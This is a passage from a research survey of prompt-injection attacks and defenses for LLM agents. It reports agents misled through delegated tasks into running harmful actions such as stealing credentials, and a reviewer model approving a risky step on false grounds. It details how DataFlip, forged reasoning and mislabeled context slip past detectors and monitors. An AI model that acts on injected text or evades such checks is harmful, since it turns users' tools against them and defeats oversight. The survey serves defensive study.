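The detector did much worse when the attacker's task was the same kind as the user's, missing 87% of texts from an attack optimized against it. Liu and colleagues explain that the attacker then needs only misleading data and no instruction, as with the bill with the changed account number.

### An instruction that passes the test

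*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (July 2025) distinguishes two ways known-answer detection can miss an attack. The detection model may ignore the injected instruction and repeat the key as asked, or it may follow an injected instruction that tells it to return the key.

The attacker can exploit the second possibility without knowing the key, because the key is in the same prompt as the attacker's text. The attacker can write an instruction to return the key if the prompt contains a test, and to carry out the attacker's task otherwise. The detector then receives the right answer, while the agent, whose prompt contains no test, carries out the task.

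Let *ε*₁ be the probability that the detection model follows the test instruction despite the injection, and *ε*₂ the probability that it follows the injected instruction. The detector misses an ordinary injection with probability *ε*₁ and an adapted injection with probability *ε*₁ + *ε*₂. If the model always followed one instruction or the other, the detector would miss every adapted injection. DataSentinel's training lowers *ε*₁ by making the model more likely to follow injected instructions, which raises *ε*₂.

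The researchers first checked whether an injected instruction could extract the key. They ran DataSentinel's detector with 500 random keys and injected text telling it to return the key followed by a signature word, so they could tell which instruction it was following. The detector returned both the key and the word in 94.8% of cases.

DataFlip is a full attack, written by hand without access to the detector's parameters. It was tested with seven kinds of injected task and 600 texts for each. The detector caught between 1.3% and 12.7% of the texts for six of the tasks. It caught 53.5% for the seventh, summarization, which was the task used in its training. The attack also worked on the models behind the detector. When the injected task was to judge the sentiment of a text, for example, the attack scored 88.8% against Claude 4 Sonnet, compared with 93.8% when there was no detector.

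*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* also reports that fine-tuning made detection worse. The fine-tuned detector missed 46.5% to 98.7% of DataFlip texts, depending on the task, while its base model missed 4.5% to 11.7%. This comparison is misleading because the base model seldom returned the key for any document, so it flagged most attacks but also 79% to 100% of clean texts.

The case against repairing the detector by further training is stronger. An attacker can phrase the same conditional instruction in more ways than training can cover. Liu and colleagues had tried a handwritten conditional attack on DataSentinel, and the detector caught it every time. DataFlip used much the same idea in different words. The training also has conflicting aims, since the model must follow injected instructions for the test to work but must not follow those that ask for the key. *How Not to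 Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* concludes that a robust detector would have to stop following injected instructions, which would make it an ordinary classifier.

### What secrecy adds

There are about eight billion strings of seven letters, so an attacker has almost no chance of guessing the key and writing it into the document in advance. Liu and colleagues compare this to cryptography, where a system can be public as long as the key stays secret. But in known-answer detection, the attacker's text reaches a model that has the key in its prompt and can copy it on request.

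Keeping the whole method secret gives more protection, at least for a while, because an attacker who does not know about a test has no reason to prepare for it. DataFlip relied on the attacker knowing roughly how the test was worded. Hiding the wording would make the attack harder to write, but *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* argues that it would still be possible because a test, unlike a real task, always has the same right answer whatever the document says.

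An attacker can also write an instruction that applies only to the real task. If the instruction tells the model to act only when the prompt asks for a payment, the model will still repeat the key in a test that asks for one, and the text will pass as clean. An attacker who sends a bill can easily guess that someone will ask an agent to pay it. The defender could make the test look more like a payment request, but the test needs an answer known in advance, and the defender can't know the right way to handle a bill before it arrives.

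Once the method is public, it still catches attackers who do not adapt to it, including those who copy old attack texts.

### Running the agent twice

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent's tool calls depend on the user's request. At each step, it runs the agent's model a second time on everything the tools have returned so far, but replaces the user's request with a neutral one that normally needs no tools. If a tool call from the normal run closely resembles one from the second run, MELON reports an attack, on the reasoning that a call made without the user's request must have come from the text the tools returned.

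When the model in MELON's second run saw only tool outputs, it tended to invent plausible tool calls, so Zhu and colleagues added a neutral request and two worked examples. A hijacked agent may also finish the user's task before starting the attacker's, while the second run can go straight to the attacker's task. MELON therefore stores all the calls from the second run and compares each new call in the original run with all of them.

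Zhu and colleagues evaluated MELON on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks. MELON combined with a defense that adds text to the prompt reduced the attack success rate to 0.32% with GPT-4o, while the agent still completed 68.72% of the users' tasks under attack.

If a bill openly orders a transfer, the agent would probably make the same transfer in both of MELON's runs, with and without the user's request, so MELON would stop it. If the bill just contains a false account number, the agent would probably pay only when the user had asked it to, so MELON would attribute the payment to the user's request.

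Known-answer detection and MELON both rely on injected text behaving the same way under test as in live use. An instruction that waits for the user's real request behaves differently, because it does nothing in MELON's second run. In one later evaluation, attacks adapted to MELON had a success rate of 82%.

### Asking which text caused a tool call

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reverses MELON's experiment. It keeps the user's request, weakens the outside text, and checks whether the agent still proposes the same tool call. The paper defines the control effect of the outside text on a call *c* as log *p*(*c*) − log *p*₀(*c*), where *p* is the probability of the call with the original text and *p*₀ is its probability with a version that keeps the facts but can no longer steer the agent. These probabilities are not available from commercial models, so AttriGuard only checks whether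 the agent still proposes the call.

A language model weakens the text by turning structured data, which can resemble a tool call, into plain sentences, and commands into reports. For example, an order to send a file becomes a statement that the text contains an order to send it. A stricter setting also tones down claims that an action is necessary. AttriGuard then runs the agent's model again on the rewritten text, along with the agent's real past actions so that the two runs do not diverge. If the second run does not use the same tool, AttriGuard blocks the original call. If it uses the same tool with different arguments, another model judges whether the original call still fits the user's task.

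In the main comparison on AgentDojo, no fixed attack succeeded against AttriGuard, but tasks took about three times as long as they did without it. He et al. also ran an automated search that knew how the defense worked and could try up to 200 texts on each of 61 cases. It succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.8% with Llama 3.3 70B. Raising the limit to 500 tries did not increase the success rate with Gemini.

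*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) runs a similar test each time a tool returns something. It first asks the model to quote any passage in the outside text that is meant to direct the agent. Software then removes those passages and checks whether the agent still proposes the same action for the same user request. AgentSentry also looks for a gradual shift over three successive tool results, since an early injection may take effect only later. When AgentSentry finds an attack, the agent continues with the cleaned text. In one set of tests, the agent completed 92% of tasks under attack when it continued and 55% when it stopped at the alarm.

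With AgentSentry in place, none of the 949 attacks in AgentDojo succeeded against any of three models, and only 2% to 5% of harmless tasks were disrupted. It did less well on 96 longer workflows, where 11 attacks succeeded. It also roughly doubled the running time.

Zhang and colleagues also tested AttriGuard and got worse results than its developers, He and colleagues, did. Fixed attacks succeeded 1.5% to 7.3% of the time, and AttriGuard interfered with 21% to 26% of harmless tasks. The two sets of results do not directly contradict each other, because the teams used different models and He and colleagues had removed 62 of 944 attack cases as outside the defense's scope. But they suggest that the zero attack success rate in the original evaluation depended on the test conditions.

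### Whether attribution escapes the assumption

AttriGuard avoids the weakness that DataFlip exploits. Known-answer detection and MELON pass text that does nothing under test. AttriGuard allows a tool call only if it appears again in the second run, so an injected instruction that does nothing under test gets its own tool call blocked. The attacker has to find text that still works after rewriting. This appears to be much harder, since the same search beat MELON in 82% of cases and AttriGuard in 6.6%.

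AgentSentry depends more on the assumption that an attack will reveal itself, because it removes only what its first question exposes. When Zhang and colleagues replaced that question with cruder changes to the user's request, attacks succeeded about 20% of the time, nearly as often as with no cleaning. They also tried disguising attacks to get past the original question, but none succeeded, and three of the disguised texts could not steer even an undefended agent. However, they used 36 prepared variations of attacks, which is a weaker test than a search that revises the attack after each failure.

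Both methods also rely on the attacker needing something like a command. All the successful attacks on AttriGuard had the same goal of making the agent visit a certain website. The search succeeded by replacing the command with a mention that more information was available there. Of the 36 variations tried on AgentSentry, 19 worked on an undefended agent, and AgentSentry stopped 17 of these. The two it missed stated a false recipient as a plain fact. It caught three other false recipients because the text around them still read like a procedure.

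Causal attribution therefore makes attacks harder and limits the attacker to actions that could plausibly belong to the user's task. A false account number still gets through, because the rewriting preserves it as a fact and it appears in both runs. He and colleagues exclude cases in which the user lets a file fully determine a critical argument, and say that attribution cannot verify whether such content is authentic. The exclusion is reasonable for a study of injected commands, but it omits a case that payment agents handle every day.

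## Tags that tell the model whose instructions count

A tag shows the model where a piece of text came from, whereas classifiers and trial runs look for signs of an attack. The application fetched the text, so it knows the source and can add the tag before the model reads it. The attacker does not set the tag, so unlike an evil bit, the tag doesn't depend on the attacker revealing itself.

A tag stops an attack only if the application labels the text correctly and the model goes by the label even when the text sounds as if it came from someone else.

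### Delimiters and spotlighting

The simplest tag is a pair of delimiters, symbols that the application puts before and after an outside document. The system prompt explains the symbols and tells the model not to obey instructions between them. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024) tests delimiters as one of three methods, together called spotlighting. Without a defense, about 60% of the paper's injections worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the document made little difference, but adding delimiters cut the success rate by about half.

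Delimiters are easy to defeat. An attacker who learns which symbols the application uses can put the closing symbol in the document, so that the text after it appears to be outside the document. Hines and colleagues advise against delimiters for this reason.

Their second method, datamarking, marks the whole document. Software replaces every space with an unusual character, and the system prompt explains what the character means. In summarization tasks, this reduced the attack success rate from about 50% to 3.1% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 40% to zero with an older model. It did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four standard language tests. An attack written without spaces would escape the marks, so Hines and colleagues suggest inserting them at random places. They also suggest choosing a new mark for each request. If the mark consists of *k* characters from a set of *N*, an attacker has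 a 1 in *N*ᵏ chance of guessing it.

The third method encodes the document, for example in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The model decodes the text as it reads. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, no attacks succeeded in summarization and 1.8% succeeded in question answering, but the model made decoding mistakes that hurt its performance on ordinary tasks. GPT-4 handled the encoded text well. An attacker can defeat some codes, such as ROT13, which shifts each letter by 13 places. Applying ROT13 twice restores the original, so if the attacker sends a command that is already shifted, the defense will turn it back into plain text.

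These results come from 1,000 synthetic documents, each carrying a variation of one attack that told the model to forget its instructions and reply with a single keyword. The attacks were static and conspicuous. Hines and colleagues also put examples of resisted attacks in the prompt, which brought the attack success rate below 5%, but they distrusted the result because the examples resembled the test attacks.

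Spotlighting's developers did not know why it works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Google DeepMind, 2025) suggests an explanation. DeepMind's version inserted a special token after every eight characters of an email's sender, subject and body. DeepMind found that this helped mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an injection, which made the model less likely to react to them. If datamarking works the same way, the marks help more by garbling the usual attack phrases than by telling the model whose text it is reading, and they would be less effective against attacks that use other phrases.

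Like Schneier, Hines and colleagues draw on the old telephone network, comparing spotlighting to moving the network's control tones to frequencies above the human voice. That change stopped callers from triggering the tones by accident, but they could still imitate them on purpose.

### Training a model to rank its sources

With spotlighting, the marks are explained in the prompt. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) instead trained an OpenAI model to rank instructions by source, with system messages from the developer first, then user messages, then tool results.

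A model that followed this ranking would still obey many lower-ranked instructions. If a developer sets up a chatbot to sell cars, it should speak Spanish when a customer asks, because that fits the developer's purpose, but it should refuse a customer's order to sell a car for $1. Wallace and colleagues call the first kind of instruction aligned and the second misaligned. They also count an instruction as misaligned if it is unrelated to the higher-ranked one.

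To create aligned training examples, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts and placed the parts at different ranks. The model learned to respond as if the whole request had come from the highest rank. For misaligned examples, it learned to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. They also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, to train a second model to write injections into search results.

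This training made GPT-3.5 Turbo much harder to attack, improving its defense against attempts to extract the system message by 63%. The model also resisted some kinds of attack that the training data had left out, including injections through tools other than a web browser. Putting the ranking in the system message without training worked far less well.

Wallace and colleagues assumed, for simplicity, that every instruction in text from tools is misaligned. They acknowledged that a model that never followed lower-ranked instructions would be much less useful, and listed the rule for tools among the things to refine. They also expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

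OpenAI has since added a rank for developers between the system and the user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the updated hierarchy as a formula. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let *C*ᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of the *i*-th source, counting from the top. The set of acceptable responses then shrinks one source at a time:

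*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if at least one response belongs to both sets, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The model follows each source unless doing so would mean disobeying a higher-ranked one. Taken literally, this rule only settles contradictions. If a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page contains an instruction to forward the user's mail, the agent can do both, so under this rule it would forward the mail. The hierarchy blocks the attack only if a higher-ranked instruction denies authority to text from tools, or if unrelated instructions count as conflicts, as they do for Wallace and colleagues. Neither condition stops a bill with a false account number.

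### StruQ and SecAlign

A simpler approach uses only two channels, one for instructions and one for data, and trains the model never to follow an instruction in the data. *StruQ* (2024) calls an input in this form a structured query. Ordinary software puts the instruction and the data into separate fields marked with reserved tokens. It also deletes any copies of those tokens from the data, so an attacker cannot fake the end of the data field, as they could with plain delimiters. The model then trains on examples with an injected instruction in the data field and learns to answer only the real one.

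*SecAlign* (2024) keeps the separate fields but changes the training. Each training sample is an ordinary task with an unrelated one added to its data. In one sample, the instruction asks for a Python function, and the data describes the function and then asks whether dinosaurs exist. Each sample includes a desirable response, which here writes the function, and an undesirable one, which answers the question about dinosaurs. Software can build the samples by joining strings, so no person has to label anything.

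SecAlign trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization, a method that teaches a model to prefer one response to another. Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, write out the loss. Let *x* be the input, *y*₊ the desirable response and *y*₋ the undesirable one. Let *π* be the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and *π*₀ the probability from a frozen copy made before this training began. The loss is:

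*L* = −average of log σ(*β*Δ), where Δ = log [*π*(*y*₊ | *x*) / *π*₀(*y*₊ | *x*)] − log [*π*(*y*₋ | *x*) / *π*₀(*y*₋ | *x*)]

The first logarithm in Δ measures how much more likely the desirable response has become since training began, and the second measures the same for the undesirable one. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* sets how strongly the loss responds to Δ. At the start, the two copies of the model are identical, so Δ is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If training makes the desirable response ten times as likely and the undesirable one a tenth as likely, Δ rises to about 4.6. With *β* at 0.1, the value Bolliger and Jäger use, the loss falls to about 0.49.

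Ordinary fine-tuning shows the model only good responses, while SecAlign also lowers the probability of bad ones. Bolliger and Jäger cite the SecAlign paper's finding that this made the gap between the log-probabilities of good and bad responses 2.8 times as large as ordinary fine-tuning did. According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), SecAlign reduced the success rate of handwritten attacks to nearly zero and did almost as well against an automated search for attack strings, though attackers who adapt to StruQ and SecAlign have since had much more success.

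The loss doesn't refer to the tag, so the model can reduce it by learning any feature that separates the injected task from the real one. About 90% of *SecAlign*'s training samples simply add the injected task to the data, as in the dinosaur example, so a model could learn to ignore whichever task comes last. This may explain why a SecAlign model in Li and colleagues' tests usually skipped the second of two harmless exam questions.

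### Role embeddings

The tags described so far mark the start and end of a passage, so the model has to keep track of which passage it is reading. Role embeddings attach the label to every token. A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. With role embeddings, the model adds a second list, which it has learned for each rank:

*E*(*x*ₜ) = *E*_token(*x*ₜ) + *E*_role(*h*ₜ)

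Here *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*, and *h*ₜ is the rank of the passage that contains it. The attacker controls the first term by choosing the words, but the application controls the second.

Bolliger and Jäger took this method from Wu and colleagues and tested it with five ranks on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Role embeddings mainly affected how readily the model refused requests. They had less effect on how often it resolved conflicts correctly, so labeling every token evidently does not make a model obey the labels.

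Their main contribution was to make the training stricter for more serious violations. They subtract an offset from *β*Δ in the loss, which forces a wider gap between the good and bad responses. If the ranks are numbered from 0 at the top to 4 at the bottom, and text of rank *j* conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction of rank *i*, the offset is *α*(*j* − *i*)(4 − *i*), where *α* is a constant. The offset is therefore 16*α* when text from a tool conflicts with the platform's rules, but only *α*, the smallest offset, when it conflicts with the user's instructions, which is the typical conflict in indirect injection.

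### When the software applies the wrong tag

Text often moves from one agent context to another. The program that runs an agent, called a harness, may let the agent delegate work to a subagent, store a goal or schedule a task for later. Each time, the harness builds a new context and has to tag the text it carries over again. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Gets Root* that harnesses for coding agents can choose the wrong tags.

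When a main agent delegates a task, the harness presents it to the subagent as a message from the user, even if the main agent copied the task from a stranger's file. A text *c* has escalated in privilege if the harness later gives it a rank *P*′(*c*) higher than the rank *P*(*c*) at which it first entered the system. The model receives only *P*′(*c*), so it cannot detect the change.

One test used GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A file in a software project contained instructions to start a server that would let outsiders run commands on the machine, which was clear from the server's code. The main agent read the code and refused. In a second version of the test, the file led the main agent to hand the job to a subagent, which received the request as a user message and started the server.

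Codex can also have another model review proposed actions before they run. In this case the reviewer recognized the action as high risk but allowed it on the false grounds that "the user explicitly approved this exact action".

He and colleagues tried 13 harmful goals, such as stealing credentials or deleting a database, on six coding agents, with up to ten attempts at each goal. Delegation achieved all 13 goals on every agent, and still did so when automatic review was switched on in the three agents that offer it. Without review, the success rate per attempt ranged from 32% on Claude Code to 100% on Codex. Three existing attacks that kept their text under the tool tag achieved none of the goals on Claude Code, Codex or Kimi. They did best on Gemini CLI, where one achieved seven goals.

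Attacks through stored goals and scheduled tasks gave similar results, achieving all 13 goals in each of the four setups tested. In another attack, the stranger's text ended up in a subagent's system prompt, which outranks the user's messages. When this prompt described the harmful behavior openly, Claude Code refused every time, but the attack achieved 55 of 117 goals across all the agents and permission settings. When the prompt pointed to a separate script containing the harmful code, the attack achieved every goal.

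These attacks still depend on the main agent delegating the work when the stranger's file suggests it. That suggestion is much easier to accept than the harmful task itself, because developers often delegate routine setup. The comparison with existing attacks is imperfect because their wording differed. But the Codex test shows that a model can refuse a request under one tag and carry it out under another, so a wrong tag can do real damage.

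The harness could fix this by recording where text came from and passing that record into each new context. This is harder when a model has rewritten the text. If the main agent reads a file and then writes a task for a subagent, the task may mix the user's instructions with a stranger's instructions from the file. Labeling everything the agent writes after reading the file as untrusted would be safe, but it would leave the subagent with no task it could obey. Some designs that enforce labels outside the model address this problem.

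The rank a piece of text starts with can depend on the harness's conventions. Many software projects contain an AGENTS.md file with guidance for coding agents. Codex loads that file as a user message, while Kimi and OpenCode give it a rank above the user's. An ordinary file in the same project enters as tool text.

### When the model goes by style

Correct tags help only if the model uses them. Ye and colleagues built simple classifiers, which they call role probes, to test whether it does. A role probe reads a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, and estimates which role the model assigns to each token.

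Ordinary conversations are unsuitable for training such a probe. Text from users has a user tag and also sounds like a user, so the probe might learn either feature. Ye and colleagues therefore took passages from the web and wrapped each in five different tags in turn, for the system, the user, the model's reasoning, its answers and its tools. The words were identical under every tag, so the probe could learn only what the tag changed inside the model.

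They then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct tags, the probe gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. That probability was 83% with all the tags removed and 85% with the whole conversation under user tags. Even under user tags, the probe gave the same text only a 2% probability of having come from the user.

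The pattern held across four models and 200 real conversations. When text written by users appeared under tool tags, as in a typical indirect injection, the probes still rated it 76% to 88% likely to be user text. The rating for tool text never exceeded 20%. The probes had learned only from tags, which suggests that tags and style affect the same internal feature and style affects it more.

An attacker can exploit this by imitating the model's own reasoning, which the model normally trusts. Ye and colleagues had another model write fake reasoning that justified a harmful request, then added it to the request. They call this attack CoT Forgery, short for "chain of thought" reasoning. On 313 harmful requests, existing attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time. CoT Forgery succeeded 17% to 52% of the time on GPT-5 family models and more than 80% of the time on three other models.

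They also planted attacks in web pages that agents were asked to summarize. An ordinary injected command to upload a file of secrets worked in 0% to 2% of cases on all but one model. With forged reasoning added, it worked in 56% to 70% of cases.

The forgeries' success depended much more on their style than on the quality of their arguments. Absurd justifications, such as that a request was acceptable because the user was wearing a green shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. When another model reworded the forgeries to keep the arguments but remove the style of the target's reasoning, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The probes gave the original forgeries a 79% probability of being the target's own reasoning, compared with 68% for its real reasoning and 29% for the reworded forgeries.

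Users have no uniform style that researchers could remove in the same way. To study ordinary injections against agents, Ye and colleagues kept the harmful command fixed and used 212 templates to vary the text around it. In 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the probe rated the command least like user text, and 70% in the group where it rated the command most like user text. Only 24% of the templates said that the command came from the user, but they made up all of the top 5% by probe rating.

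The rise from 2% to 70% is a correlation, and a template could make a command more persuasive for reasons unrelated to its apparent source, though higher ratings also predicted success among the templates that claimed to quote the user. The rewording experiment is better evidence that style causes the failure, but it tested harmful requests in a chat, not a stranger's text in a tool result. The four probed models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models might separate roles better.

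A similar problem affects system prompts. Ye and colleagues found that the probes rated text as less system-like the further it was from the start of the context. Inserting more system tags had no effect. This may explain why long system prompts lose some of their authority.

In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much each instruction contributed to the model's next word, and found that lower-ranked instructions often contributed more than higher-ranked ones. Their method strengthens the stored representation of the higher-ranked instruction and weakens that of the lower-ranked one. On one benchmark of conflicting instructions, this raised the rate at which models obeyed the system from under 18% to as much as 92%, without any training. But using the method requires knowing which passages conflict, so somebody would first have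 to find an injection hidden in a long document.

### Training against attackers

Ye and colleagues argue that a model can resist an injection either by perceiving that the command came from a tool, which should work whatever the wording, or by having memorized what attacks look like. They think current defenses rely mostly on memorization, so new wording can get through.

Newer models recognize forged reasoning more often. When He and colleagues tried CoT Forgery on six coding agents, it achieved four of the 13 goals on Gemini CLI and none on the other five. They report that the forgery often made the attack more conspicuous. The models may have learned to distinguish their own reasoning from text written by someone else, or they may have learned what this published attack looks like.

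OpenAI's IH-Challenge is the best evidence that training can make a model follow the hierarchy under attack. Guo and colleagues gave a model simple tasks with a clear rule from a higher-ranked source, such as to include a certain word or not to reveal a PIN. Another model wrote a lower-ranked message to make the first model break the rule, tested it, and revised it after each failure. A short program checked whether the response obeyed the rule. Some tasks contained requests that only looked forbidden, so that the model would not learn to refuse everything.

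The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini, then paid 127 people to attack the original and trained models, with a bounty of usually $510 for each combination of model and task type, shared among those who succeeded. The attackers could revise their attempts as often as they liked. The original model withstood attack on 63.8% of tasks, and the trained model on 88.2%. The success rate of individual attempts fell from 1.5% to 0.4%. Adding a second model to check the responses reduced the share of tasks on which attackers succeeded from 11.7% to 7.1%.

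The training had modest drawbacks. The model's scores on science and mathematics questions did not fall, but it won 66% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 71%, and did slightly worse on a measure of user preference.

These results weaken the claim that training only teaches a model to recognize old attacks, because the human attackers could invent new ones. But they attacked the same types of tasks the model had trained on, such as keeping a PIN secret, and did not try to hijack an agent through its email. Training raised resistance from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal benchmark for injections against agents, but the attacks in that benchmark are static. On a public benchmark, resistance rose only from 88% to 91%.

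Guo and colleagues also trained an attacking model against the finished defender, which could no longer adapt. The attacker's success rate started low and climbed steadily. They measured only behavior, so it remains unclear whether the defender had become better at perceiving roles. Role probes could help answer this, as Ye and colleagues suggest.

### How well current models follow the hierarchy

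McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), of the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions in *IH-BENCHMARK*. In some tests, a user asked the model to break a rule in the system message. In others, a tool returned text meant to change how the model carried out the user's request. The table shows the share of conflicts in which the model followed the higher-ranked instruction.

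| Model | System over user | User over tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

Closed models followed the user's instructions in 79.3% of conflicts with a tool, compared with 55.5% for open-weight models. For some models, how well they defend system messages is a poor guide to how well they resist tools. Grok 4.20, for example, defended system messages nearly as well as Claude Opus 4.6 but was far easier to influence through a tool.

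On average, models resisted 80.3% of attempts to make them disclose information, but only 49.8% of attempts to change the format of their answer, for example by switching to another language. They resisted 45.4% of attempts to make them misreport what a tool had returned. A changed format is usually harmless, but false information about a bill or a contract could do as much damage as an unauthorized action.

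Warning the model that tool text might contain an attack raised average resistance from 63.4% to 76.2%, but the effect varied widely between models. Grok 4.20 went from 31.0% to 88.9%, whereas Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which started from almost the same level, reached only 35.2%. Models also resisted instructions simply added to the tool's text more often (75.4%) than instructions accompanied by a fake boundary, an acknowledgment of the real content and a request to switch tasks (64.0%).

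McCauley and colleagues examined 10,000 responses that had resisted an instruction from a tool and found that 96% had fully or substantially completed the user's task, so the best scores do not come from refusing to work.

Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score shows that a model can follow the hierarchy against a large set of known attacks. But the attacks were static, and the score applies only when the tags are right. By getting the harness to change the tag, He and colleagues led models including the later Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to pursue all 13 of their harmful goals.

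### Tags and hardware privilege

Wallace and colleagues based the instruction hierarchy on how computers protect the operating system. A processor records whether the code it is running belongs to the operating system's core, called the kernel, or to an ordinary program. In the simplest design, this record is a single bit. If an ordinary program attempts an operation reserved for the kernel, the processor blocks it. Wallace and colleagues compare a language model without a hierarchy to a computer that runs every instruction in kernel mode.

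A role tag resembles the privilege bit in that the attacker does not set it, at least if the application removes any fake tags from outside text. But the processor's circuits check the bit before each restricted operation, regardless of how the program is written. A language model has no such check. It processes the tag along with all the other text, and the tag's influence depends on the model's training and on the text itself.

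Mislabeling by a harness closely resembles the operating system bugs that attackers look for so they can run their code with kernel privileges. Developers can find and fix such mistakes one at a time. Role confusion has no equivalent in hardware, because a program cannot gain privileges by imitating the kernel.

Tags are also too coarse to express who has authority. McCauley and colleagues point out that a developer may want an agent to obey one tool, such as a program that checks permissions. The tag does not distinguish that program's answer from a stranger's web page, because both arrive as tool text.

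A correctly applied tag gives the model accurate information about which channel a text came through, but it does not guarantee that the model will act on that information. Training makes this more likely, but even after training with IH-Challenge, about one in 250 attempts by human attackers succeeded. A processor that let ordinary programs into the kernel once in every 250 attempts would offer almost no protection, because a program can try millions of times a second.

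## Asking models and tools to declare what they intend

A role tag records where a text came from but not what the agent will do with it, so some defenses ask for a declaration. A tool can state whether it changes anything, a model can list the instructions it is following, and an agent can write out its reasoning for a monitor to read. Software or a person then uses the declaration to decide whether to let the agent act.

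### Tools that describe themselves

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). The client, which is the application running the agent, requests a list of tools from the server that offers them. Under the current specification, each entry on the list has a name, a description and a format for the arguments, and can also have annotations that describe how the tool behaves (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026).

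A post on the protocol's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), explains the four yes-or-no annotations and what a client should assume when the server leaves one out:

| Annotation | What "yes" means | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | No |
| Destructive | The tool's changes may destroy something | Yes |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call is safe | No |
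| Open-world | The tool deals with outside parties | Yes |

Clients mostly use annotations to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. A client might run a read-only tool without asking but warn the user before a destructive one deletes files.

The destructive annotation is close to an evil bit, because the server that offers the tool also sets the flag. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it could not trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server. The designers compromised by calling all annotations hints and requiring clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

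The defaults are safer than those in Bellovin's joke. His firewall had to let through any packet without the evil bit set, whereas a client should assume that a tool without annotations is destructive. An attacker therefore gains nothing by leaving the annotations out and has to lie. But lying is easy, since a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. The protection depends on which servers the client trusts, and according to the Model Context Protocol post, most clients trust any server the user has installed.

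A false annotation causes the client's software to skip a confirmation it should have shown, whether or not the annotation affects the model. A hostile tool description affects the model itself, which uses descriptions to choose tools and work out how to use them. An attacker can put instructions in the description that may change how the agent uses its other tools, even if it never calls the hostile one. This is prompt injection through an untrusted tool list. A client can ignore annotations it does not trust, but it cannot simply drop the descriptions, because the model needs them.

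Accurate annotations don't stop injections that arrive by another route. In the bill example, the annotations correctly describe the file-opening tool as read-only and the payment tool as making changes that are hard to undo. The second annotation could still help by prompting the client to show the user the account number before the money leaves. The blog post recommends that developers use annotations for conveniences like this and rely on network controls or isolation for guarantees.

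### Asking the model which instructions it is following

A developer could ask the agent whether it has encountered an injection. An agent that recognized the attack would probably have refused to follow it, so a "yes" is mainly useful as a warning to the user. A "no" is unreliable because the agent may have missed the attack, and the injected text can also tell it to answer "no".

*Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense called IntentGuard. The model lists the instructions it intends to follow, and ordinary software then checks where each one came from. The list can be useful even if the model notices nothing suspicious, because the model only has to repeat the instructions.

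IntentGuard works with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Software starts the reasoning with a sentence that commits the model to listing the instructions it intends to follow. When the model outputs the marker that ends its reasoning, the software replaces the marker with a request to revise the list, in case the intended instructions have changed. The prompt also contains a worked example in which a malicious instruction appears only in the revised list.

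The software then compares each listed instruction with short stretches of the input and looks for high word overlap. If an instruction matches text from an untrusted source, IntentGuard either asks the user to confirm or masks the matching text and runs the model again.

Kang and colleagues tested IntentGuard on AgentDojo and on Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on websites, with two open models, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20B. In their strongest attack, another language model repeatedly revised the injection using the target's reasoning. Without a defense, this attack succeeded 72% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. IntentGuard reduced the success rate to between 8.5% and 10.9%, while PromptArmor, running on the same models, only reduced it to about 66%.

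IntentGuard raised no false alarms on clean tasks, and the agents' performance on those tasks fell in only one of four settings, from 84% to 81%. False alarms would be much harder to avoid on everyday email, because Kang and colleagues count every instruction from an untrusted source as malicious. They accept that some tasks, such as completing a to-do list in an email, require the agent to follow such instructions, and argue that the user should then explicitly mark the relevant text as trusted.

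The researchers also checked whether the lists were accurate, by comparing them with what the agent did under the strongest attack on AgentDojo:

| | Listed by the model | Not listed |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out | 19.3% | 10.9% |
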